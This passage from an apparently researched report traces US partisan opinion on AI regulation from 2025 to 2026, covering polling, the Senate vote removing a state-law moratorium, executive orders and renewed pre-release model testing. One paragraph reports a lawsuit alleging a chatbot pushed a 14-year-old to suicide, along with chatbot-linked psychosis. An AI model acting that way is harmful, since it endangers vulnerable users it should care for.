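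The two parties were equally worried in June 2025 because their trends were crossing. If both trends continued, Democrats would become the more worried party, as Republicans had been before.

The party-in-power effect could explain some of this, but not most of the Democratic rise, because 15 of the 20 points came between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president. The arrival of ChatGPT in late November 2022 is a more likely cause. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), concern among all adults rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. Comparisons with 2021 are not exact because Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that year and changed the wording slightly afterward.

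The Republican decline is harder to explain. It happened between the August 2023 and June 2025 surveys, which alone cannot show whether it began before Trump took office.

Concern about AI in daily life also extends well beyond the dangers that Biden's order addressed. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Pew asked 1,515 of those who saw high risks for their main reason. The largest group, 27%, mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or dependent on AI. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% human control over AI, and 11% people using AI for bad purposes such as scams and hacking. Many worried voters were thus thinking about something other than tests of frontier models,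 and may not have noticed when the government stopped requiring companies to report those tests.

### Whom voters trusted to regulate AI

Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more about whether to trust the government to regulate AI. Pew surveyed 3,605 adults from 24 to 30 March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the 2023 AI order. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States "a lot" or "some" to regulate AI effectively, while 38% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats had little or no trust.

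In Pew's 2024 survey, when Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had expressed distrust. The two questions were worded differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but wording alone can't explain a 32-point drop in Republican distrust. The obvious explanation is that their own party now ran the government. Democratic distrust hardly moved, which is hard to explain if only the change of president mattered. Perhaps many Democrats already doubted that Washington could keep up with the technology.

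The same survey found the reverse pattern for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the EU more than their own government to do this. Vance had attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris six weeks earlier, but Republicans may have distrusted the EU long before that. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

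A Republican who trusts Trump's officials to handle AI sensibly has less reason to object when they drop one of Biden's rules. This trust may have made the retreat easier without making anyone want it.

### Whether Republicans still wanted regulation

Three other polls asked about regulation itself. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports telephone interviews with 1,562 adults from 3 to 7 April. UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 1,000 people from 4 to 9 April. The University of Maryland researchers repeated their 2024 survey of voters with 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August, just after the administration published its AI Action Plan. They published the results in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating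 Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI | Quinnipiac University | 83% | 57% | 26 |
| The government should strictly regulate AI | UMass Amherst | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| AI that makes important decisions about people should pass a government test before use | Program for Public Consultation | 81% | 84% | −3 |
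| The government should be able to audit such AI and make companies fix it | Program for Public Consultation | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| Companies should tell the government on request how they trained it | Program for Public Consultation | 76% | 77% | −1 |

The Quinnipiac gap of 26 points is wider than any in the 2023 and 2024 polls on regulation, and it is the best evidence from 2025 that the parties were moving apart. But the question asked people to judge the government then in office, which gave Democrats an extra reason to answer "no". Republicans were also less sure of their views, with 24% giving no opinion, compared with 10% of Democrats. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats thought the government was doing too little, a gap of 16 points. Ten weeks after Trump ended the reporting duty, only 19% of all Republicans said the government was doing enough,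 and three times as many wanted more regulation.

The UMass Amherst poll measured support for strict regulation, not opinions of the government's record. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), the political scientists behind the poll, found that party had no significant effect on that support after accounting for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. They concluded that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind" on regulating AI.

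That conclusion is too strong, because ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, and a statistical model that includes both may attribute to ideology a difference that also separates the parties. A sample of 1,000 could also miss a modest effect. The 54% of Republicans in favour was only a narrow majority, and the poll's margin of error was 3.7 points for the whole sample. Still, the result suggests that a person's party added little to what ideology and background already predicted, as one would expect if Republican voters had not yet learned to treat opposition to AI regulation as their party's position.

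Similar shares of Democrats (60%) and Republicans (53%) also believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to Eichen and colleagues.

### What voters chose after hearing both sides

The Maryland researchers' questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked about specific proposals. It compared testing AI in advance to testing new drugs. The testing proposal covered AI that makes decisions such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an approved outside body would check whether each program complied with the law, was secure and was free of bias, and a program that failed could not go into general use. This was stricter than anything in Biden's order, although it applied to a different kind of AI.

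Before choosing, people read five arguments on each side about testing, and two on each side about disclosing how companies had trained their AI. The most persuasive objection to testing was that federal bureaucrats would build their own political bias into the tests. 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found it convincing, and Trump and Vance had made similar complaints about ideological bias. Still, 84% of Republicans ultimately supported the tests, so many of those who found the objection convincing must have supported them anyway.

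Support among all respondents had hardly changed since 2024. Republican support, however, had risen by eight points for tests before use and by ten for disclosure, while Democratic support had fallen by seven points for tests and five for disclosure.

Republicans had become less worried about AI in Pew's surveys and more willing to let the government regulate it in Maryland's. The party-in-power effect could explain both results, since Republicans may worry less when Trump is president and also be readier to give powers to an administration they trust. The Maryland surveys are not directly comparable, because the 2024 survey covered registered voters and the 2025 one covered all adults, and neither sample was random. Still, they provide no evidence that Republican voters had followed the administration away from regulation.

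Among the quarter of the sample living in the most Republican states, 74% favoured testing AI before use, compared with 85% in the most Democratic states. Republican senators and governors from safe states could therefore support AI rules without defying their voters, and many did in the summer of 2025.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Congress did not vote on any of the three steps of the retreat. Its clearest vote on AI regulation that summer concerned a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans had put into the large tax and spending bill that Trump wanted Congress to pass.

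Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the measure began as a ban on any state regulation of AI. Lawmakers then changed it so that only states that held back from regulating AI could receive certain federal subsidies for broadband internet or AI infrastructure. Eichen and colleagues put these subsidies at $500 million.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had suggested a moratorium at a hearing in May, where Sam Altman told him that OpenAI would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had passed no rules of its own, so the moratorium would leave the companies without any.

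In the last days before the vote, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Critics noticed that states still couldn't have enforced rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase that companies could have argued over in court for years.

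Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. With Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, she proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey joined them, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 the next morning, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the whole bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

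The margin exaggerates how far senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise had collapsed. Jim Steyer, who ran the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the measure had looked as if it might survive. Senators who liked the idea had little reason to vote for it at four in the morning when it was going to fail anyway, so the negotiations before the vote are a better guide to Republican opinion than the vote.

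Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" when they spoke the night before. If Cruz's account is right, Blackburn blocked an AI policy that Trump supported, in the bill he most wanted, and almost every other Republican senator then voted with her.

### Why Republicans opposed the moratorium

Blackburn mainly argued that the states had acted where Congress had failed. She told the Senate that states were protecting children online and protecting performers, broadcasters and authors from AI copies of their voices and faces. In a statement to MeriTalk, she warned that the compromise could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not object to national rules overriding state laws, provided Congress passed them first, and she named the Kids Online Safety Act as an example.

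Her reasons were partly local, since Nashville's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act. Axios (2025) reported that some other Republicans believed their states already had valuable AI regulations and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. A senator from a rural state might have voted to remove the moratorium simply to keep the broadband money, whatever their view of AI regulation.

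Governors were the other main source of opposition to the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led a letter to Congress from a majority of Republican governors. Eichen and colleagues counted 17 governors who publicly opposed the measure, along with state legislators and attorneys general from both parties. After the vote, Sanders called the result a "monumental win" for Republican governors and for Trump's bill. She evidently did not want the moratorium's defeat to be seen as a loss for Trump.

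Cruz blamed the outcome on outside interests, including China, California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted states to impose "woke AI". He didn't mention the Republican governors and legislators who had campaigned against him. He repeated the cultural argument from the party's platform against Biden's order, but this time it failed to persuade most of his colleagues.

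Tech Brew (2025) described a wider conflict between the party's populist wing and its allies in Silicon Valley. By that autumn, Senate Republicans had opened an investigation into major AI companies over child safety, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining chatbot companions. Stories of suicides and psychosis linked to chatbots had become more common. Megan Garcia of Florida, one of the parents who had lobbied against the moratorium, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

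Child safety could unite Republicans who distrusted large technology companies and those who wanted to protect families. Biden's commitments had centred on a different issue, testing whether frontier models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### From the Senate to an executive order

The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. Three weeks after the Senate vote, it published the AI Action Plan. According to GovTech's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*, the plan could make states choose between enforcing their AI regulations and receiving federal funds. This was similar to the method senators had just rejected, but agencies would apply it to money they already controlled. In the autumn, Republican leaders in the House considered adding limits on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but left them out after members of both parties objected.

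Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that the administration considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety.

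That exemption met one of Blackburn's objections, but the order could not block state laws by itself, as the moratorium would have. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did in January with the one that created Biden's reporting duty, but cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override state laws within its powers, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding, and state laws stayed in force unless a court or a legislature removed them.

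Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from the day after Trump signed the order until 15 December. Only 11% said the president should regulate AI, while 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Voters were divided over who should write the rules, so opponents of the order could not claim a clear public mandate for state regulation either.

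Voters agreed more on how to develop AI. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but a majority of every group in the poll's report chose caution. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen seven points in two years, to 63%, and ten points among Democrats.

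The executive branch carried out the retreat of early 2025 without a vote in Congress and while most Republican voters still favoured regulation. The administration's allies needed legislation to weaken the states' AI rules as well, but Republican senators and governors divided over it and the attempt failed.

Blackburn and the governors were defending laws that their own states had passed, and their arguments against the moratorium did not concern the reporting duty, the Paris declaration or the AISI. A senator could oppose the moratorium in July to protect Tennessee's musicians and still welcome the end of Biden's order. The opposition to the moratorium therefore does not show that Congress would have saved Biden's commitments if asked.

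## 2026: how far voters divided by party

By 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about AI more than they had under Biden, but the gap depended on the question. The parties were furthest apart on Trump's record and closest on whether companies should test their models. Majorities of both still wanted more regulation.

### Confidence in the government

Pew Research Center asked the same question in August 2024 and February 2026, under different presidents. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 5,119 adults rated how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

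| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| The government to regulate AI | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Companies to act responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Companies to act responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

The gap between the parties in confidence in the government went from 16 points in one direction to 13 in the other, a swing of 29 points. Democrats' confidence shifted by 20 points and Republicans' by nine in the opposite direction. In both years, though, most supporters of each party had little or no confidence in the government, so the public was not polarized on the question.

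The answers also don't measure support for regulation. A Democrat who wants strict rules may have lost confidence because Trump dropped some, while a Republican who dislikes rules may have gained confidence for the same reason.

Democrats seem to have become the more distrustful party soon after Trump took office. In March 2025, Pew asked a slightly different question about trust, and Anderson and Bishop found distrust 18 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The different wording makes levels of distrust hard to compare between the surveys, but the party gaps are easier to compare because the wording probably affected both parties similarly. If so, the reversal was complete by the tenth week of Trump's term, and the gap did not widen over the next eleven months.

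A change of president could explain most of the swing. If it made Republicans 14.5 points less doubtful and Democrats 14.5 points more doubtful, while other causes raised doubt by 5.5 points in both parties, the totals would match Pew's results by party and fit the five-point rise among all adults. Other combinations would fit too, but anyone who attributes the swing to the presidency alone has to explain why Democrats moved twice as far as Republicans.

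Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* reported that 63% of 1,005 registered voters polled in January 2026 lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. That share had stayed about the same since 2023, so national opinion looked stable while the parties were switching positions. Supporters of Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement were one of the few groups in which a majority, 57%, had confidence.

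### Support for regulation and other views

In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 77% answered "too little", compared with 53% of Republicans (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). When the center repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people, the figures had risen to 80% and 58% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

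Two October surveys included very similar questions. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults.

Other pollsters asked people what they wanted, but not how they judged the government's actions. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* covers a February survey of 1,032 adults. Verasight polled 2,840 registered voters for *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026). CNA reported that Reuters and Ipsos asked voters in early October whether they supported stricter regulation. The AI Policy Institute asked about testing new models before their release.

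Pollsters also covered the speed of AI development, the danger of extinction and international cooperation. Boston 25 News reported the results of an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) described a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. For *Trump and AI*, an online poll in mid-September, pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first.

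| Subject | Position | Source | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's record | Too little regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government's record | Too little regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government's record | Not doing enough to regulate | The Pulse of NH | October | 80% | 54% | 26 |
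| Government's record | Too little regulation | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Desired rules | Regulation of AI | Axios | February | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Desired rules | Significant regulation | Verasight | April | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| Desired rules | Stricter regulation | CNA | October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Desired rules | Tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
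| Priorities | Public interest before innovation | Balara | May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Priorities | Safety before innovation | *Trump and AI* | September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Pace | AI is developing too fast | Boston 25 News | September | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Extinction | High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Other countries | Coordinate with them on AI rules | Balara | May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |

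In every poll, more than half of each party supported regulation, but the Republican majority was sometimes slim. Annenberg's first survey found 53% support among only 510 Republicans, a sample small enough that sampling error alone could explain the difference from 50%.

The Annenberg surveys are the best check on whether the gap between the parties grew during the year, because they used the same wording each time. The gap went from 24 points to 22, well within the margin of error. It had been 26 points when Quinnipiac asked a similar question in April 2025. This evidence suggests that the gap widened around the time Trump took office and then stopped growing.

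Majorities of Democrats and Republicans clearly disagreed only on the question about other countries. About six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The public was therefore polarized on this question by the definition used here. Of the questions asked, this was the closest to what Biden's officials had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

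The Fox result is weak evidence that Vance's speech in Paris changed Republican opinion. The poll offered only two options, and one of them, acting independently, fits a general Republican preference in foreign policy that is much older than the AI debate. Most Republicans in the University of Maryland's 2024 survey had supported international inspections of large AI projects, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show that Republican voters changed their minds.

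### How wording affects the gap

The gap between the parties was 18 to 26 points on questions about the government's record and −5 to 19 points on questions about desired rules. As with Quinnipiac's question, people who judged the record were also judging Trump. The Reuters question, which had the widest gap on desired rules, was about "stricter" regulation, a wording that invites comparison with what the government was already doing.

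*Trump and AI* shows this effect within a single sample. Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI policy was 86% among Democrats and 18% among Republicans, a gap of 68 points, but the two groups were only seven points apart on whether safety should come before innovation. The same people answered both questions over the same two days, so the contrast must come from the questions rather than from differences in sampling.

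In Annenberg's first survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The question compared two politicians and did not measure support for regulation, on which Democrats and Republicans in the same sample were 24 points apart. The 65-point gap over Harris and Trump was also the smallest on any issue in that part of the survey. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points.

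Reported support also depends on how much regulation the question describes. When Verasight asked people to choose between significant, some and minimal regulation, 57% of all respondents chose significant, 34% some and 9% minimal. A pollster could report 91% support by combining the first two answers, or a modest majority by counting only the first.

The same applies to extinction. Only a third of adults told ABC and its partners that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, but 62% of registered voters in the Reuters poll agreed that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. Respondents could agree with the Reuters statement if they thought this was merely possible.

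In a September poll by Politico and the research firm Public First, 2,064 adults chose among several levels of risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) broke down the results by how people had voted in 2024. On both the left and the right, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right. The two sides differed more on what to do, with 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanting to pause AI development.

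Sponsors influence results mainly through the questions they choose. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, has good reason to ask about tests and not about Trump. Its result could still be true, since the Maryland researchers, who had no such campaign, also found that Republicans and Democrats supported government tests at nearly the same rate in 2025. The University of Southern California survey, which found the highest support for regulation in both parties, was done for a podcast about AI, data centres and trust. If it raised complaints about data centres first, that may have made people more likely to favour regulation.

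### Views of AI itself

Republicans were more positive about AI than Democrats were. In the October ABC poll, 63% of Democrats said AI was bad for society, while 51% of Republicans said it was good. In Fox News' April poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Verasight found that 53% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

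Public opinion on whether AI is a good thing only narrowly met the definition of polarized used here, because the Republican majorities were too small to be certain of. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that ended on 3 March, Republicans were 33% positive and 33% negative about AI, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

Opinion could also move quickly. The progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October. A month earlier, the figures had been 42% and 51%, according to its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026).

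In Annenberg's first survey, 43% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive" thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Republicans could therefore come to view AI more favourably and still support regulation.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI, although some headlines suggested otherwise. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a two-point Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* claimed a "significant advantage" for Democrats.

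| Source | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsmax | February–March | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% both about the same |
| Fox News | April | 51% | 46% | None reported |
| Rothschild | September | 40% | 42% | None reported |
| The Pulse of NH | October | 26% | 19% | 49% neither |

Much of the variation comes from the choices pollsters offered. In the Fox poll, 97% of voters named a party, compared with 39% in the NBC poll, which counted people who thought neither party was doing well. A voter with no real preference may still pick a party if the pollster offers no other choice. The AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, and about four in ten did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

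The leads were mostly small. The Republican lead in the Times poll and the Democratic lead in the Fox poll were both within the margin of error. In the spring, Navigator Research found that 23% trusted Democrats and 25% trusted Republicans. By October, Democrats led in both the ABC and Navigator polls, but in the ABC poll far more people trusted neither party.

Timing may explain part of the contrast between the September polls. The Times interviewed voters from 8 to 13 September, finishing the day before Trump responded to growing public anxiety about AI, as Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) noted. Rasmussen began on 16 September. The two pollsters also interviewed different kinds of voters, so their results cannot show how people reacted to Trump.

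Party leaders had given voters little guidance on AI. Rothschild said Democrats lacked a unified vision and some Republicans were more nuanced than Trump, who favoured building AI as fast as possible. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally on the hard right, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both wanted federal action on AI.

### When Republican support for AI overtook Democratic support

Polls taken months apart cannot show exactly when the parties began to move, so Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, surveyed a few people every day. From 18 April 2024, an automated system recruited 11 new American adults a day through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. By 31 May 2026 it had collected 8,551 answers.

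People rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale. Jones scored the answers from −3 (strongest disagreement) to +3 (strongest agreement). Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. He estimated that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then fell by nearly one point a year.

To compare the parties, Jones averaged the daily answers by month. Republican support rose above Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election, and stayed higher. Trump had not yet taken office, so no new AI policy could have caused the change.

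The first month with higher Republican support is uncertain because eleven people a day is only about 330 a month, and only some of them belong to each party. Prolific's users also volunteer for surveys, so they may follow technology and the news more closely than other people. The long run of months with higher Republican support is more reliable than the date of the first one.

Jones offered three possible explanations: Republicans liked the increasing commercialization of AI, Democrats disliked its association with Elon Musk, or people saw more benefit in a powerful technology when their own party was about to control the government. He called these speculation, because the survey did not test them.

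A gap among voters appeared in December 2024, a month before Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, which complicates the claim that leaders moved first. But the gap cannot have caused Trump's promise to revoke the order, which he made a year earlier, or his party's decision to put the revocation in its July 2024 platform. Voters can also want AI development to continue and still want the government to regulate it.

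### What researchers know about elite cues

Voters and politicians in the same party usually hold similar views, but that alone does not show who influenced whom. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which are repeated surveys of the same people, to compare people's views before an issue became prominent with their views and votes afterwards.

One of Lenz's cases was George W. Bush's proposal, in the 2000 election, to let workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Lenz found little sign that voters switched to the candidate who shared their view of the plan. More often, they learned where the candidates stood and then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. He found a similar pattern in most of his other cases. Voters did judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy, but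 rarely on their policies.

Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009) examined a slower process, in which American voters' ideologies had come to match their parties much more closely since the 1970s. Using decades of national surveys, including panels, he argued that this happened because politicians had first moved apart and made it clearer what each party stood for. When people's party and ideology conflicted, they were more likely to change their ideology than their party.

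On this account, voters need clear cues from party leaders before they divide by party, and leaders had not given them any on AI. Levendusky himself said of Annenberg's 2026 survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". This wait may help explain why voters divided by party much less over AI regulation than over most issues.

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how cues from Trump affected people's policy views. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either to him. They told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported a conservative one, and gave a comparison group no cue. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about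 politics, strong Republicans and those who approved of Trump.

Participants in a survey experiment are sure to notice the cue, but people often miss cues from real politicians. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard therefore studied real events in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021). They interviewed the same Danes five times around two sudden policy reversals by political parties, on unemployment benefits and early retirement. Those parties' supporters quickly and substantially changed their own opinions, even when the new policy contradicted their earlier beliefs.

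These results suggest that Trump could have turned many Republicans against AI regulation if he had campaigned prominently against it. But the Danish reversals dominated the news and affected benefits that people knew well. Fewer than 1% of voters in the Times poll called AI or data centres the most important issue for their vote, so many Republicans may never have noticed that their party had changed course on AI safety.

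### Cue-following and the party-in-power effect

Cue-following and the party-in-power effect should show up differently in polls. If Republicans followed Trump's cues, they should have moved towards his position on the policy itself, and most of that shift should last after he leaves office. The party-in-power effect should mainly change how much people trust the government, begin around the election and reverse when the other party wins.

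Pew's results on confidence in the government fit the party-in-power effect better. Confidence moved in opposite directions in the two parties, and by March 2025 the party that had been less confident was apparently the more confident one. Republicans could have become more confident in a government led by Trump without accepting any argument against safety rules.

The size of the shifts is harder to explain by the change of president. Davide Morisi, John Jost and Vishal Singh analysed five decades of American surveys in *An Asymmetrical "President-in-Power" Effect* (2019) and found that a change of president affected conservatives' trust in government more than liberals', and Republicans' more than Democrats'. But on AI, Democratic confidence fell by more than twice as much as Republican confidence rose. Democrats were probably also responding to something else, such as the administration's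 AI policies or the technology's rapid progress.

Republican support for regulation showed no large decline under Trump, which suggests that Republicans did not follow his cues on the issue. In August 2024, 55% of Republicans told Pew that they worried more about too little regulation than too much. In October 2026, nearly two years into Trump's presidency, 61% supported stricter rules in the Reuters poll and 54% told ABC that the government was doing too little. The polls asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

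The party-in-power effect could have hidden some cue-following, though. If Trump's presidency made some Republicans more willing to let the government regulate AI while his arguments persuaded others to oppose it, the two changes would partly cancel out, and polls would show little change.

Data centres provide a clearer test of whether Republican voters follow Trump, because he firmly and publicly supported building them. Despite his support, Republican opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% to 54% between early 2026 and the summer in Annenberg's surveys. But residents can see a data centre's effects for themselves, for example in their electricity bills. Few people have direct experience of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so they are more likely to rely on cues from party leaders on that issue.

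Voters' views of companies provide some evidence of cues. The party-in-power effect does not directly explain why the parties moved apart on whether companies would act responsibly, since a change of president does not change who runs a company. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction.

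The gap for Anthropic was only one point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products because it refused to let them be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If Republicans had become more favourable to every AI company under Trump, Anthropic should have benefited too. Perhaps some Republicans had noticed which companies he favoured. However, the pollsters had not asked about Anthropic before 2026, so they could not show whether its reputation had changed.

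Republicans also disagreed about Trump's handling of AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Both groups belonged to the president's party, so the party-in-power effect alone cannot explain the difference. MAGA Republicans may have followed Trump's cues more closely, or Republicans who disagreed with him may have been less inclined to call themselves MAGA.

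The politicians whom Trump needed in Congress also had particular reason to listen to primary voters, who choose the parties' candidates. Verasight found that 71% of people who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 57% of the whole sample. It did not publish separate figures for Republican primary voters, who may have been less keen on regulation than Democratic ones. Even so, the result suggests that the most engaged voters had not turned against regulation.

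A panel survey begun before the 2024 election would separate the two effects more reliably than any of these polls, because researchers could see whether Republicans who learned Trump's position on AI safety changed their views more than those who did not. The next change of party in the White House would provide another test.

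## 2026: the administration returns to some oversight

In June 2026, a year after Lutnick took "safety" out of the AISI's name, Trump asked AI companies to show the government their most capable new models before releasing them. By December, his administration had also signed an accord with six technology companies, agreed with China on a way to report AI incidents, and created a task force on AI. These measures placed no legal obligations on companies, but they were a change of course for a president who had revoked the 2023 AI order on his first day back in office.

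### An order postponed, then signed

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared misuse, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. OpenAI also announced a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The law firm A&O Shearman said the two announcements drew attention to the danger to critical infrastructure and reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

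Officials then drafted an executive order that would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for security risks (CyberScoop, 2026). The White House invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off a few hours beforehand. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). He also told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

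The Washington Times (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke to Trump before he made the decision. Sacks had at first indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that it would work as a licensing system in practice and delay new models, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). He also worried that a future administration could easily make the tests compulsory.

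The industry as a whole did not oppose the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described technology companies as broadly supportive of testing, and the leading ones already did it voluntarily through CAISI. It was unclear whether a company that gave the American government a model up to 90 days before release could also share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

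Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden's had placed on AI developers, presenting the new order as a continuation of his 2025 policy. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) called the order a notable departure.

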